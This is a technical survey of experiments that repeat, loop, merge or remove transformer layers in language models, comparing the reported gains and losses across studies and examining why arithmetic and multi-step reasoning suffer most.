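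The best-known example is a 2024 experiment that Ng (2026) describes in the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy*. Ng took Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model from Alibaba, and tested all 3,240 possible blocks on two small probes. In one, the model answered 16 hard arithmetic questions without writing out any steps, with partial credit for nearly correct digits. In the other, it rated the emotions of people in social scenes. The best block was layers 45 to 51, counting from 0. Running these seven layers twice requires about 9% more computation but no extra memory for weights.

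Ng applied the change to a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted it to a public ranking of open models, where it took first place. Its scores improved on five of the six benchmarks and fell on the sixth, which tests instruction following. The largest gain, on a test of reasoning about long stories called MuSR, is reported as 17.72%, and the average gain as 2.61%. These figures are consistent with each other only as relative changes. In points, MuSR rose from 20.1 to 23.7, and the average rose from 43.6 to 44.8.

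Ng also tried running a single middle layer several times, which almost always hurt performance, usually a lot. Ng's explanation is that the layers in a block are like the steps of a recipe, useful only together. In GLM-4.7, a newer model, repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the block ended at about layers 43 to 46. These results fit Ng's explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that later layers in a block correct what earlier ones wrote, so adding the block's combined update twice may do less harm than adding any one layer's update twice.

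A second pass through a block can still overshoot. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of Gemma 2 2B three times in a row, trying every start and end layer. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, repeating any block made the model worse, and repeating some brought it close to chance.

They then blended the passes by averaging the new stream after each pass with the streams from all earlier passes, including the normal one, and using the average as the next input. If a block wrote the same update every time, three plain passes would add it three times, but three blended passes would add it only about 1.8 times. With blending, looping the best block, layers 10 to 13, raised the WinoGrande score from 68.75% to 69.53%. As a control, they replaced the change from looping with random noise of the same size,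 which mostly left scores at or slightly below the baseline. This suggests that the extra passes are more useful than random changes to the stream.

*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) applies a related method to the four middle layers of a model. It treats a transformer's layers as steps in solving a differential equation and replaces plain repetition with a Runge–Kutta method, which computes the update several times and takes a weighted sum of the results. In standard Runge–Kutta methods the weights add up to one, so the total update is about as large as the update from one pass.

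### How much of the gain comes from choosing the block

Anyone who tries every block and reports the best one's score on the same questions used to pick it will usually find a gain, even if no block helps. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and therefore 666 possible blocks. Suppose repeating a block randomly flips 100 of 1,000 answers between right and wrong. The score would typically change by about ten answers, or one point, and the best of 666 independent blocks would look about three points better than the original model. Real blocks overlap and many do harm, so the inflation should be smaller, but it is still large enough to account for most of the gains above.

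In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of sweep on Qwen3-8B, using questions in six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Running layers 18 to 22 twice raised accuracy most. Repeating blocks that included layers from both sides of layer 6 made accuracy collapse. That boundary is probably real, because the drop is large and the model's predictions also change sharply there. The gain from layers 18 to 22 is less certain, because the paper used the same questions to find the block and to measure the gain.

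Their main experiment separates those two steps. For each of six models, they searched for combinations of skipped and repeated blocks that made the model answer a maths question correctly. On the easiest questions, Qwen3-8B solved 48.2% normally, and the search found a working combination for 88.5%. But the search required the answer key, so a user couldn't obtain that score. When Westerhoff and colleagues chose one combination per difficulty level using validation questions and applied it to new questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by about half a point on average.

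Only Qwen3-32B gained clearly from a fixed combination. At the second-hardest level, its score rose from 16.6% to 33.5%. The test cut answers off after 50 tokens, and the changed model answered sooner, so it didn't necessarily reason better. On MMLU-Pro, combinations that corrected Qwen3-8B's wrong answers often depended on which letter was correct. When Westerhoff and colleagues moved the same options to different letters, these combinations did worse than the ordinary model.

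*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) predicts which blocks are good to repeat from the sizes of layers' updates and how they vary across about ten or more texts, which avoids a compute-intensive sweep. Repeating an early three-layer block in Mistral 7B raised its score on a reasoning probe from 29.4% to 70.6%. These percentages are consistent with a 17-question probe on which the model got 5 right before the change and 12 after. On a broader set of 250 questions, repetition lowered Mistral's score from 52.8% to 47.2%.

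The table compares results on the material used to choose or check a block with results on other material. Each figure is a change in percentage points.

| Study and model | Block chosen or checked on | Change there | Change on other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ng, Qwen2-72B | two small probes | positive | +1.1 on average over six benchmarks |
| Lys and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, blended | WinoGrande | +0.8 | +0.4 on average over five benchmarks |
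| Panuganti, Mistral 7B | reasoning probe | +41.2 | −5.6 |
| Westerhoff and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, skips and repeats | training and validation questions | not comparable | −0.5 on average over five levels |

Choosing which block to repeat by its test score inflates the gain, sometimes enormously. Ng's result is the most credible because the six benchmarks were not used to choose the block, and a gain of about one point for 9% more computation is believable. But it comes from one model. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* has the right design for this question, because it applies a single recipe to 45 combinations of model and benchmark without tuning it to any of them, and it reports improvements.

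The evidence conflicts on which models benefit. Panuganti found gains of 0.4 to 10 points in four models of up to 3 billion parameters and losses in two models of about 7 billion. Ng found no block that helped small models across tasks and expects large models to benefit more. Panuganti's gains are also hard to interpret because the scoring accepted any response that contained the expected text, which can reward rambling. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that duplicating the attention sublayers of the first layers once or twice often helped, with or without fine-tuning. This is surprising because those layers are fragile when skipped or moved, but duplication keeps everything they normally write.

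### Models trained to reuse their layers

A model can work with repeated layers if it is trained with them. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applies the same block repeatedly, and ALBERT, a compact version of BERT from 2019, uses one set of weights for all its layers. Imposing this structure on Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large after training ruins their performance, but a layer that is shared during training can learn to write an update that remains useful on every pass.

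Kapl and colleagues compared such looped models with ordinary ones of the same width. In the table, "stored" counts the layers that have their own weights, and "run" counts every pass. The loss is measured on held-out text. The reasoning tasks include copying words and tracking the values of variables.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | Loss | Factual questions | Reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
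| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Four layers, looped six times | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 15.1 | 33.8 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 35.4 |
| Twelve layers, looped twice | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 41.2 |
| Only the middle four looped, four times | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 17.0 | 39.9 |
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 34.6 |

Looping four layers six times doubled the reasoning score, nearly matching an ordinary model with 24 separate layers. Looping helped less on factual questions, probably because storing knowledge requires distinct weights. With twelve stored layers, looping improved reasoning but made the loss slightly worse than running the layers once, so Kapl and colleagues' claim that looping consistently helps at a fixed number of parameters is too strong.

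Repeating a four-layer block in frozen models rarely helped ordinary models, but it raised the accuracy of depth-grown models on a word-copying task by up to a factor of two. The blocks of a depth-grown model began as copies of one another, so they may still perform related computations. One extra pass gave most of the gain, and more than two usually reduced it.

In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted existing models of about 1 billion parameters into looped ones. They removed six of TinyLlama's 22 layers, kept four at the start and four at the end, and looped the middle eight as a block. Before each pass, a small added matrix mixes the output of the starting layers back in, so the original input stays available however many times the block runs. They then trained the model on 52 billion tokens, half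 of them ordinary web text meant to repair the damage from removing layers.

With 32 passes, the converted model scored 51.2% on GSM8K, compared with 45.2% for the unconverted model after the same training. On MMLU they scored about the same (44.8% and 44.4%). However, 32 passes take 264 layer runs per token instead of 22, twelve times as many. With a single pass, the converted model scored only 26.5% on GSM8K.

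An operator might want both a quick single pass and a slower looped one from the same weights. Shen, Zhao and Li (2026), in *One Model, Two Paths*, found that training only the looped output can make the single pass worse. Training on both outputs greatly reduced this decline and kept the gain from looping, mainly because of how heavily it counted the single-pass error.

### Looping one layer or the whole stack

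A trained model can repeat its layers in different orders. For three layers and two loops, *per-layer looping* runs 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and *full-stack looping* runs 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Per-layer looping is the closest trained equivalent of single-layer repeat, though it still uses every layer. Ekbote and colleagues compared these orders in models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They also tried both orders on only the middle third of the layers, running the first and last thirds once.

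In models of 100 and 200 million parameters, per-layer looping could compete with full-stack looping when there were only two loops. From 300 million parameters upwards, looping the full stack or the middle block as a unit worked better. Full-stack looping generally gave the lowest prediction error for a given number of parameters, while looping the middle block worked best when training computation was limited. Looping the attention and feed-forward sublayers separately gave much worse results as the number of loops grew. Repeating a layer seems to help more when other layers update the residual stream between repetitions, which agrees with Ng's finding that single layers are poor candidates for repetition.

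Ekbote and colleagues also gave each loop its own small adjustment to the shared weights. With two loops this hardly helped, but with four or eight it clearly lowered the error while adding 1.1% to 4.3% more parameters to a model of 300 million. Doubling the number of distinct layers added 51.4% more parameters and lowered the error further, for about the same training computation. So even when weights are trained for reuse, the model does better if they vary somewhat between passes.

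### Different jobs on a similar input

Llama 2 7B's performance collapses when its middle layers are replaced by repeated copies of the centre layer, but it holds up fairly well when the original layers run out of order. The likeliest explanation, given by Sun and colleagues, is that middle layers can use each other's output but perform different operations on it. Successive layers may still refine a shared estimate, as Greff and colleagues proposed, but they can't all be applying the same refinement step.

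The test is less informative about how different the layers' jobs are. It compares every layer with only the centre layer, and overshoot greatly worsens the model's performance even if some layers in the window do nearly the same work. A window made up of two or three groups of similar layers would also fail. How much the jobs differ probably also varies between models. Garcia found that most neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B can replace each other with little change to the output, while no neighbours in Qwen3-8B are as interchangeable. Copying one layer across three or five slots in both models would show whether that similarity extends beyond immediate neighbours.

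## Merging the weights of neighbouring layers to shrink a model

Layer merging aims to reduce both the weights a model stores and the steps it runs by replacing two or more neighbouring layers with one layer of normal size. Single-layer repeat reduces only the weights, and pairing reduces only the steps. The merged model is an ordinary, shallower transformer that runs on a single GPU with standard software. Deleting layers gives the same savings, so merging is worthwhile only if it preserves more of the model's abilities.

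### Why averaging two layers' weights fails

The simplest method averages the layers' weight matrices. When Calvo González and colleagues did this in Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose almost exactly as much as when they deleted the same layers. They suspect averaging fails because the matrices did not start from the same initial values. Averaging often works for two differently fine-tuned copies of one model, which start from identical weights.

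Garcia found that layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium can replace each other with a KL divergence of only 0.036 nats, but using a layer with their average weights gave a divergence of 1.85 nats, 51 times as much. In another test, averaging one pair of neighbouring layers raised perplexity from 19 to about 149, while deleting a layer raised it only to 20.

Two layers can compute the same function even when averaging their weights produces a different one. For example, suppose two feed-forward sublayers, A and B, have two hidden units each. In each sublayer, the first matrix computes the hidden units from the input, a nonlinear function replaces any negative value with zero, and the second matrix computes the output. Both matrices in A are the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Both matrices in B are the swap matrix, which exchanges a vector's two numbers.

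| Sublayer | Rows of both matrices | Hidden units for input (3, 1) | Output for (3, 1) | Output for (1, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| B | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Average of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

A and B compute the same function, because B swaps the numbers and then swaps them back. But averaging their weights produces a sublayer that gives the same output for (3, 1) and (1, 3), so it no longer computes that function. Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, the hidden units of different layers have no common order after training.

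Ignoring the nonlinear step shows what survives in general. If layer i multiplies its input by Uᵢ and then by Vᵢ, the averaged layer computes

¼ (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + V₁U₂ + V₂U₁) x.

Merging two layers leaves each layer's own update at a quarter of its strength. The last two terms combine one layer's first matrix with the other's second matrix, a combination that never occurred in training. With M layers, each update shrinks to 1/M² of its strength, so merging a wide window leaves very little of it. This may be why merging layers had much the same effect as deleting them in Llama 2 7B. In GPT-2 Medium, the mismatched terms probably did additional harm.

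Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Layer as Puzzle Pieces*, tested whether merging attention weights or feed-forward weights does the damage. They cut Llama 2 7B to 23 layers, then merged the attention weights, the feed-forward weights, or both from layers 19 and 20 in various proportions. Every mixture had a higher perplexity than simply keeping layer 20, even when only attention weights were mixed. The attention result seems to conflict with their argument that skip connections keep attention weights, but not feed-forward weights, aligned between layers. It isn't surprising, though, since a layer's attention heads can come in any order, as its feed-forward neurons can.

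### Putting the hidden units in the same order first

If the order of the units is the problem, one remedy is to match them up before averaging. Verma, Murray and Duh (2025), in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, do this for a window of feed-forward sublayers:

1. They run about 10,000 tokens through the model and record the value of every hidden unit just before the nonlinear function.
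2. They compute the correlation between each unit of a sublayer and each unit of the first sublayer in the window.
3. They find the one-to-one matching of units with the highest total correlation.
4. They reorder the sublayer's units to follow this matching, which doesn't change what it computes, and then average all the sublayers.

In the example, this would put B's units back in A's order, so both of B's matrices would become the identity and the average would be exact.

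Every slot in the window then uses the averaged sublayer. Each slot still runs, so the method saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of steps. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text for the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned every version, including the unmodified model, on this kind of text.

| Feed-forward sublayers removed | Averaged without matching | Averaged after matching |
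| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16.16 | 16.16 |
| 12 | 17.39 | 17.27 |
| 18 | 19.01 | 18.66 |
| 35 | 23.02 | 21.31 |

Matching helped at every level of sharing, but only a little until nearly all the sublayers shared one set of weights. Fine-tuning for up to 100,000 steps probably accounted for most of the models' performance. When Verma and colleagues picked windows at random, the fine-tuned models reached perplexities of 17.1 to 18.3, about as good as the 17.3 they got with a window chosen by testing. Their results therefore don't show that matching alone would fix a merge like Garcia's. Matching also can't help if the two layers do different jobs, because then their units have no counterparts.

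Merging can be exact if the model is trained for it. *Rethinking Vision Transformer Depth via Structural Reparameterization* (2025) describes image models whose layers run as parallel branches for part of their training, while the branches' outputs are gradually combined. Adding up the branches' matrices then gives one ordinary layer, which turns a 12-layer model into a 6-layer one. The merge is exact because W₁x + W₂x = (W₁ + W₂)x, but this requires the branches to read the same input and add their results before the next nonlinear step, and two layers of a frozen language model do neither.

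### Adding up weight differences in a sliding window

In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) pick a base layer and add to its weights the difference between each of the other layers being merged and the base, instead of plainly averaging the layers. If the method adds these differences in full, as its description suggests, merging two layers gives base + (other − base), which is the other layer. Merging two layers is then the same as deleting the base, and only merges of three or more layers create new weights.

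The method works down from the top of the model:

1. It leaves the first two layers and the last one alone, because their outputs resemble those of other layers least.
2. It merges the highest remaining layer with the one below.
3. It runs ten text samples through the merged and the original model and compares their final hidden vectors by cosine similarity.
4. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, it widens the window by one layer and tries again. Otherwise it fixes the merge and starts a new window.

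As printed, the algorithm keeps the merge that fell below the threshold instead of the last one that met it. Anyone reimplementing it should check this step against the released code.

Ding and colleagues removed 20% of Llama 2 7B in this way. Its average score on seven tests of common sense and science fell from 66.8 to 57.4, then rose to 61.9 after fine-tuning with LoRA. Llama 3 8B lost less, falling from 70.2 to 67.0 after the same treatment. With 35% removed, the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B scored 51.9, slightly below the 52.3 of a model whose layers were deleted instead of merged. Without fine-tuning, their merging rule scored higher on HellaSwag than both deletion and plain averaging.

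The 20% version used 18% less memory and took 2.34 seconds to generate 128 tokens on one GPU, compared with 2.73 for the original. That is 14% less time, but part of the difference may be noise. Two deletion methods produced models of the same size, which should run equally fast, but Ding and colleagues timed them at 2.53 and 2.59 seconds.

### Keeping the most important units of both layers

Wang and colleagues' own method, CoMe, builds the merged layer from whole channels (columns of the weight matrices) taken from each layer, without mixing the units of different layers. It scores each channel by multiplying the average size of its input by the total size of its weights, which estimates how much the output would change without that channel. It then finds the neighbouring layers that together change the direction of the stream least, and fills one layer of normal size with their highest-scoring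 channels. The layer that changes the stream's direction more contributes more channels. The method repeats this until the model is small enough.

If a merged feed-forward sublayer contains some hidden units from each of two layers, all of them read the same input and the model adds up their outputs. This is the same as running the two layers in parallel and summing their outputs, but with some units missing from each. The merged layer therefore loses the interaction term (the effect of the first layer's output on the second) as well as the discarded units.

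The same is true of the method in *FlattenGPT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They argue that deleting whole layers throws away what those layers learned, while thinning every layer preserves more but leaves the depth unchanged. According to Papernotes' summary, they first join two neighbouring layers into one of double width, which keeps all the weights, and then remove channels until the layer is back to normal width. They join layers whose inputs are very similar, which makes sense because the second layer then loses little by reading the first layer's input. The double-width layer closely resembles a pair of layers in Calvo González and colleagues' Layer Parallelism, so the accuracy of a paired model is a rough guide to how much accuracy the first step loses.

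To measure how much merging contributes, Wang and colleagues ran CoMe and three methods that merge layers by weighted sums, each with and without its merging step. Without that step, a method keeps one intact layer from each group. They removed 30% of Llama 2 7B, which originally averaged 62.1 over seven benchmarks and had a perplexity of 5.5 on Wikipedia text. They did no recovery training on any version.

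| Method | Average score, merged | Average score, one layer kept | Perplexity, merged | Perplexity, one layer kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MKA | 46.4 | 46.2 | 455 | 455 |
| LaCo | 44.7 | 45.1 | 42.7 | 21.2 |
| FuseGPT | 45.9 | 45.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| CoMe | 48.2 | 46.1 | 16.5 | 21.3 |

The three weighted-sum methods gained almost nothing from merging, and LaCo's perplexity doubled. CoMe gained two points. This is good evidence that selecting units works better than averaging them, but the gain is small next to the 14 points the model lost.

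Wang and colleagues then used *distillation*, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They trained each merged layer to reproduce the output of the original layers it replaced. The average score rose from 48.2 to 52.6 and perplexity fell from 16.5 to 8.5. Training all the merged layers together worked better than training them one at a time, which reached an average score of only 50.8.

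The final model reportedly kept 83% of the original accuracy. Guessing would score about 32 on average across the seven benchmarks, so the model kept about 68% of its margin over guessing. Merging cut its MMLU score from 45.6% to 25.5%, about chance level, and distillation raised it only to 26.5%. Qwen3 4B kept more knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 73.0% to 32.7% and recovered to 41.1% after distillation, while its average over all seven benchmarks fell from 66.4 to 42.4 and recovered to 47.2.

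### Training one layer to do the work of two

The methods so far build the merged layer from the weights of the old ones. In *XMerge*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) instead train one layer of the pair to reproduce the output of the two layers run in sequence, which includes the interaction term that concatenation drops. They record the stream entering and leaving the pair on 128 passages of Wikipedia text, then adjust all the layer's weights for 300 steps to bring its output closer to the recorded one. The merged layer has half as many weights as the pair and can't match the pair's output exactly.

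The method measures how much each layer changes the size and direction of the residual stream. It scales the two measures to be comparable, scores each layer by the larger one, and removes the layer with the lowest score. Without the 300 training steps, it did worse than existing methods, so the gain comes mainly from the training.

Hu and Ramachandran tested seven Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, using a score that combines 22 tasks. The table shows the average share of the original score that the models kept. ShortGPT deletes the layers that change the stream's direction least. The last column uses the best of four rival merging methods for each model, which makes its results look better than they should, since a user couldn't know the best method in advance.

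| Layers removed | XMerge | Deletion (ShortGPT) | Best other merging method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| 4 | 69% | 54% | 60% |

When only one layer was removed, deleting it worked as well as XMerge and better than every other merging method. When four were removed, XMerge beat the best alternative on six of the seven models, but three of those leads were small enough to be chance. The loss also varied a lot between models. Llama 3 8B kept 95% of its score after losing four of its 32 layers, while Qwen3-8B kept 74% after losing four of 36. This fits Garcia's finding that neighbouring layers are much better substitutes for each other in Llama 3.1 8B than in Qwen3-8B.

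Merging can also damage a model in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. The rival method MKA had the best task score on Qwen3-1.7B with four layers removed, but the merged model's perplexity was 440, compared with 15 for the original.

### Grouping layers that are not neighbours

Nearly all these methods combine neighbours. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, argue that this misses much of the redundancy. For every pair of layers in 13 models, they compared the residual stream after one layer with the residual stream after the other, using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. They report 3.6 to 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs among non-neighbours as among neighbours.

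Those ratios compare counts, and a model has far more non-neighbouring pairs of layers than neighbouring ones. A 28-layer model has 27 neighbouring pairs and 351 others. The table converts some of the counts into shares.

| Model | Neighbouring pairs above 0.8 | Other pairs above 0.8 | Reported ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3-3B | 35 of 35 (100%) | 555 of 595 (93%) | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 of 31 (100%) | 376 of 465 (81%) | 12.1 |
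| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 27 (96%) | 125 of 351 (36%) | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 of 35 (91%) | 114 of 595 (19%) | 3.6 |

Neighbouring layers are more likely to be similar in all four models. Much of the similarity also arises because the stream after layer 20 contains everything that was in it after layer 10. Verma and colleagues avoided this effect by comparing only what the feed-forward sublayers add. They still found groups of similar feed-forward sublayers, but no such groups among the attention sublayers. Distant layers do leave similar streams, but this doesn't show that they perform the same computation.

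Despite its name, Usama and Jung's *Fusion via Community Mining* deletes layers rather than merging their weights. It groups the layers by the similarities between all pairs, with one group for each layer the smaller model should have. From each group it keeps the layer that changes the stream's direction most. It then orders the remaining layers by the earliest position in each group and fine-tunes the model with LoRA for 500 steps. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 0 to 2 fell into the same group as some of the last layers, so a late layer could end up running near the start.

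The number of layers in each model was halved, and the result was compared with other methods by perplexity on Wikipedia text, after all of them had the same fine-tuning. DeltaLLM shares weights between neighbouring layers and adds small corrections. FlattenGPT and sliding-window merging were tested without their own recovery steps, so the ranking is more reliable than the perplexity values.

| Model | Original | Deletion (ShortGPT) | FlattenGPT | Sliding window | DeltaLLM | Community Mining |
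| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 41.2 | 35.6 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 42.8 | 40.1 | 44.6 | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 32.5 | 29.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 28.4 | 4,962 | 472 | 32.8 | 32.2 |

Community Mining had the lowest perplexity in three of these four models and in 12 of all 13, although two of those leads were too small to be reliable. But every method made the models much worse. Even Qwen2.5-7B's best perplexity was four times the original, and its average on five reasoning tests fell from 72.9% to 55.5%. The compressed model had 46% fewer parameters and generated tokens 84% faster on one GPU. Community Mining's advantage disappeared when the three models other than Mistral kept two thirds of their layers. Qwen2.5-7B then had a perplexity of 12.5 with Community Mining, 12.3 with deletion and 11.9 with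 DeltaLLM.

Usama and Jung also tested averaging the weights of each group instead of keeping its most typical layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, averaging gave a perplexity of 57.2, compared with 35.0 for keeping one layer. Both versions had the same 500 steps of fine-tuning, which were not enough to repair the averaged weights.

### Choosing between merging and pairing

Pairing loses much less accuracy than merging for each step it removes. In Llama 2 7B, pairing removed seven of 32 steps and lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, with no training. Ding and colleagues' 20% version of the same model, equivalent in size to removing six layers, lost 9.4 points before fine-tuning and 4.9 after it. The two teams used different sets of seven benchmarks, but that can't explain such a large gap.

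Pairing layers saves time only with a second GPU, and it saves no memory. Merging makes more sense when a model has to run on one GPU or barely fits on it. If memory is the only problem, though, storing the weights with fewer bits is a better first step. Verma and colleagues' merging reduced GPT-2 Large to 80% of its original storage. Converting the merged weights to eight-bit numbers reduced it to 22%, and perplexity stayed at 17.3.

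If the model also has to be faster on one GPU, the number of layers removed matters more than the merging method. For one or two layers, deletion is simpler, and the evidence for anything more elaborate is weak. For about four or more, it is worth training the surviving layers to reproduce the output of the layers they replace, as Hu and Ramachandran do. They estimate that the faster generation makes up for that training after tens of thousands of requests. Removing four layers gave an average speed-up of only 1.17 times in their tests, so, as with pairing, a smaller model may be the better choice. With any method, the final check should include a knowledge test such as MMLU, because CoMe's version of Llama 2 7B did no better than guessing on MMLU despite a respectable perplexity.

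## Checking arithmetic and multi-step reasoning, where the damage is greatest

A rearranged model with a good MMLU score may no longer be able to do arithmetic. Sun and colleagues found that under most rearrangements of Llama 2 7B's middle layers, including reversing them, skipping some, and running them in parallel and averaging the outputs, scores fell fastest on GSM8K (maths word problems) and ARC (science questions). Scores held up better on HellaSwag (common sense) and WinoGrande (pronoun resolution).

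"Transformer Layers as Painters" concludes that maths and reasoning depend more on layer order than "semantic" tasks do, and suggests that some step-by-step reasoning happens within a single pass through the layers. Its division of the tasks is questionable because it describes ARC as a test of abstract reasoning, but many ARC questions test school knowledge. The drop in GSM8K scores could also have other causes.

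### The right plan with the wrong sums

One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes. Sun and colleagues compared the full Llama 2 7B's answer with the answer from a version that ran a few middle layers in parallel and averaged their outputs.

| Calculation | Full model | Parallel version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorts, 16.50 × 3 | 49.50 | 50.50 |
| Pants, 22.50 × 3 | 67.50 | 70.50 |
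| Shoes, 42 × 3 | 126 | 142 |
| Total | 243 | 192.50 |

The parallel version chose the right operations in the right order but got every result wrong. Its three products add up to 263, but it gave a total of 192.50. That is 50.50 + 142, so it seems to have left out the pants. If the window follows the same count as in the paper's other examples, it contained only three of the model's 32 layers.

Models with a layer missing make similar mistakes. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B and asked the model how long a reader would need for 120 pages. It correctly worked out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, but then calculated 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. In an example from *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a model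 with a layer removed set up a problem about eggs correctly but gave 32 × 6 as 364. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are.

### Serial steps, long answers or strict scoring

Sun and colleagues explain the damage by saying that a calculation needs several layers to run in order. For example, one layer might have to finish a partial result before another can use it. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes such a mechanism, in which a transformer splits a calculation into parallel streams and then combines the partial results. The layers that compute the streams could run side by side, but any layer that combines them would have to run afterwards.

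Another explanation is that small errors add up over a long answer. Suppose rearranging the layers lowers the chance of getting each token right from 99.9% to 99.5%. The chance of making no mistake in a 100-token answer then falls from 90% to 61%, while the chance of getting a one-token answer right falls by only 0.4 percentage points. This calculation overstates the effect, since many wording errors are harmless.

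A final GSM8K score can't distinguish between these two explanations. When Zhang and colleagues converted a frozen Llama 3.1 8B to their Ladder design, it kept only 12% of its GSM8K score. A 2% chance of a fatal error at each token of a 100-token answer would cause a drop about this large. So would a 59% chance of getting each of four calculations right. The clothing example fits the second explanation better, because rare errors spread evenly over the answer would be unlikely to hit all four calculations and nothing else.

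Guessing on multiple-choice questions can't explain the difference, because Sun and colleagues' rescaled scores already allow for it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and a rearrangement halves that. Its score falls from 60% to 30% with free answers, but only from 70% to 47.5% with four options and guessing, so the model looks more robust on the multiple-choice test. After rescaling, both scores fall to 0.5.

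Multiple choice has another advantage that rescaling doesn't remove. If the right answer's probability falls from 60% to 30% and a nonsense token rises to 35%, a freely generated answer will usually be wrong. A multiple-choice test compares only the listed options, so it will still count the question as correct if the right answer outranks the others.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the options, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and late layers also lowered scores substantially. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of strict scoring from that of answer length, because writing an answer changes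 both.

### Why ARC falls too

ARC is a multiple-choice test, so its fast decline can't be due to long written answers or to the lack of a minimum score that guessing would earn. The pairing results from Calvo González and colleagues help here because they report ARC's easy and challenging questions separately. The table shows how much of its margin over guessing each model kept.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, 9 pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 8 pairs |
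| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Easy | 92% | 75% |
| HellaSwag | 91% | 77% |
| WinoGrande | 80% | 55% |
| ARC Challenge | 74% | 49% |

The two ARC sets have the same format and cover the same school subjects, but scores fell far more on the harder one, ARC Challenge. Harder questions may need more steps done in order. But the unmodified models were also less confident on them, with Llama 2 7B scoring 52% on ARC Challenge and 81% on ARC Easy, so a small disturbance could change more answers even if no reasoning steps were involved.

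Performance was much worse on WinoGrande than on HellaSwag, although Sun and colleagues group the two together. MMLU, largely a knowledge test, lost even more of its margin than ARC Challenge under the same pairing. So at least for pairing, whether a task is classed as reasoning or semantic predicts the damage poorly.

### Evidence from removing layers

Removing layers, instead of rearranging them, comes closest to separating the explanations. Nepal and colleagues removed each layer in turn from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on maths problems fell by 60% to 80% when they removed certain layers, mainly layers 15 and 18 in Llama and layer 23 in Qwen (counting from 0). On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops from removing a layer outside the fragile early ones were 10% to 30%.

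TriviaQA has no options to guess from, so requiring free answers doesn't by itself make a test fragile. However, Nepal and colleagues scored TriviaQA leniently, accepting any response that contained the right answer.

Shrestha and colleagues tested models on arithmetic problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, by comparing the probabilities of the ten digits. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially lowered accuracy on 200 such problems. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy averaged 29% over three model families, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Long answers therefore can't fully explain the damage to arithmetic, at least when layers are missing.

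They also checked whether the models were producing worse text in general. Removing layers around those that mattered most for maths and coding in Qwen and Llama left the text largely fluent, without unusual repetition. The models also still summarised news articles well. The coding errors resembled the arithmetic errors, since removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B made unbalanced parentheses much more common.

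Song and colleagues found similarly sharp drops in Qwen3-8B. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 caused some of the largest losses on GSM8K, the worst of which exceeded 50 points. Layer 23 is within layers 15 to 30, where Garcia found most of the harmless swaps in this model. A small average effect on next-token predictions doesn't guarantee that the model can still do maths.

### Why removal isn't enough to show that order matters

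If a model fails at arithmetic when layer 23 is removed, it depends on that layer's update, but this doesn't show that layer 23 depends on layer 22's update. Shuffling, reversing and pairing layers all keep layer 23, so a layer can be essential and still be safe to move.

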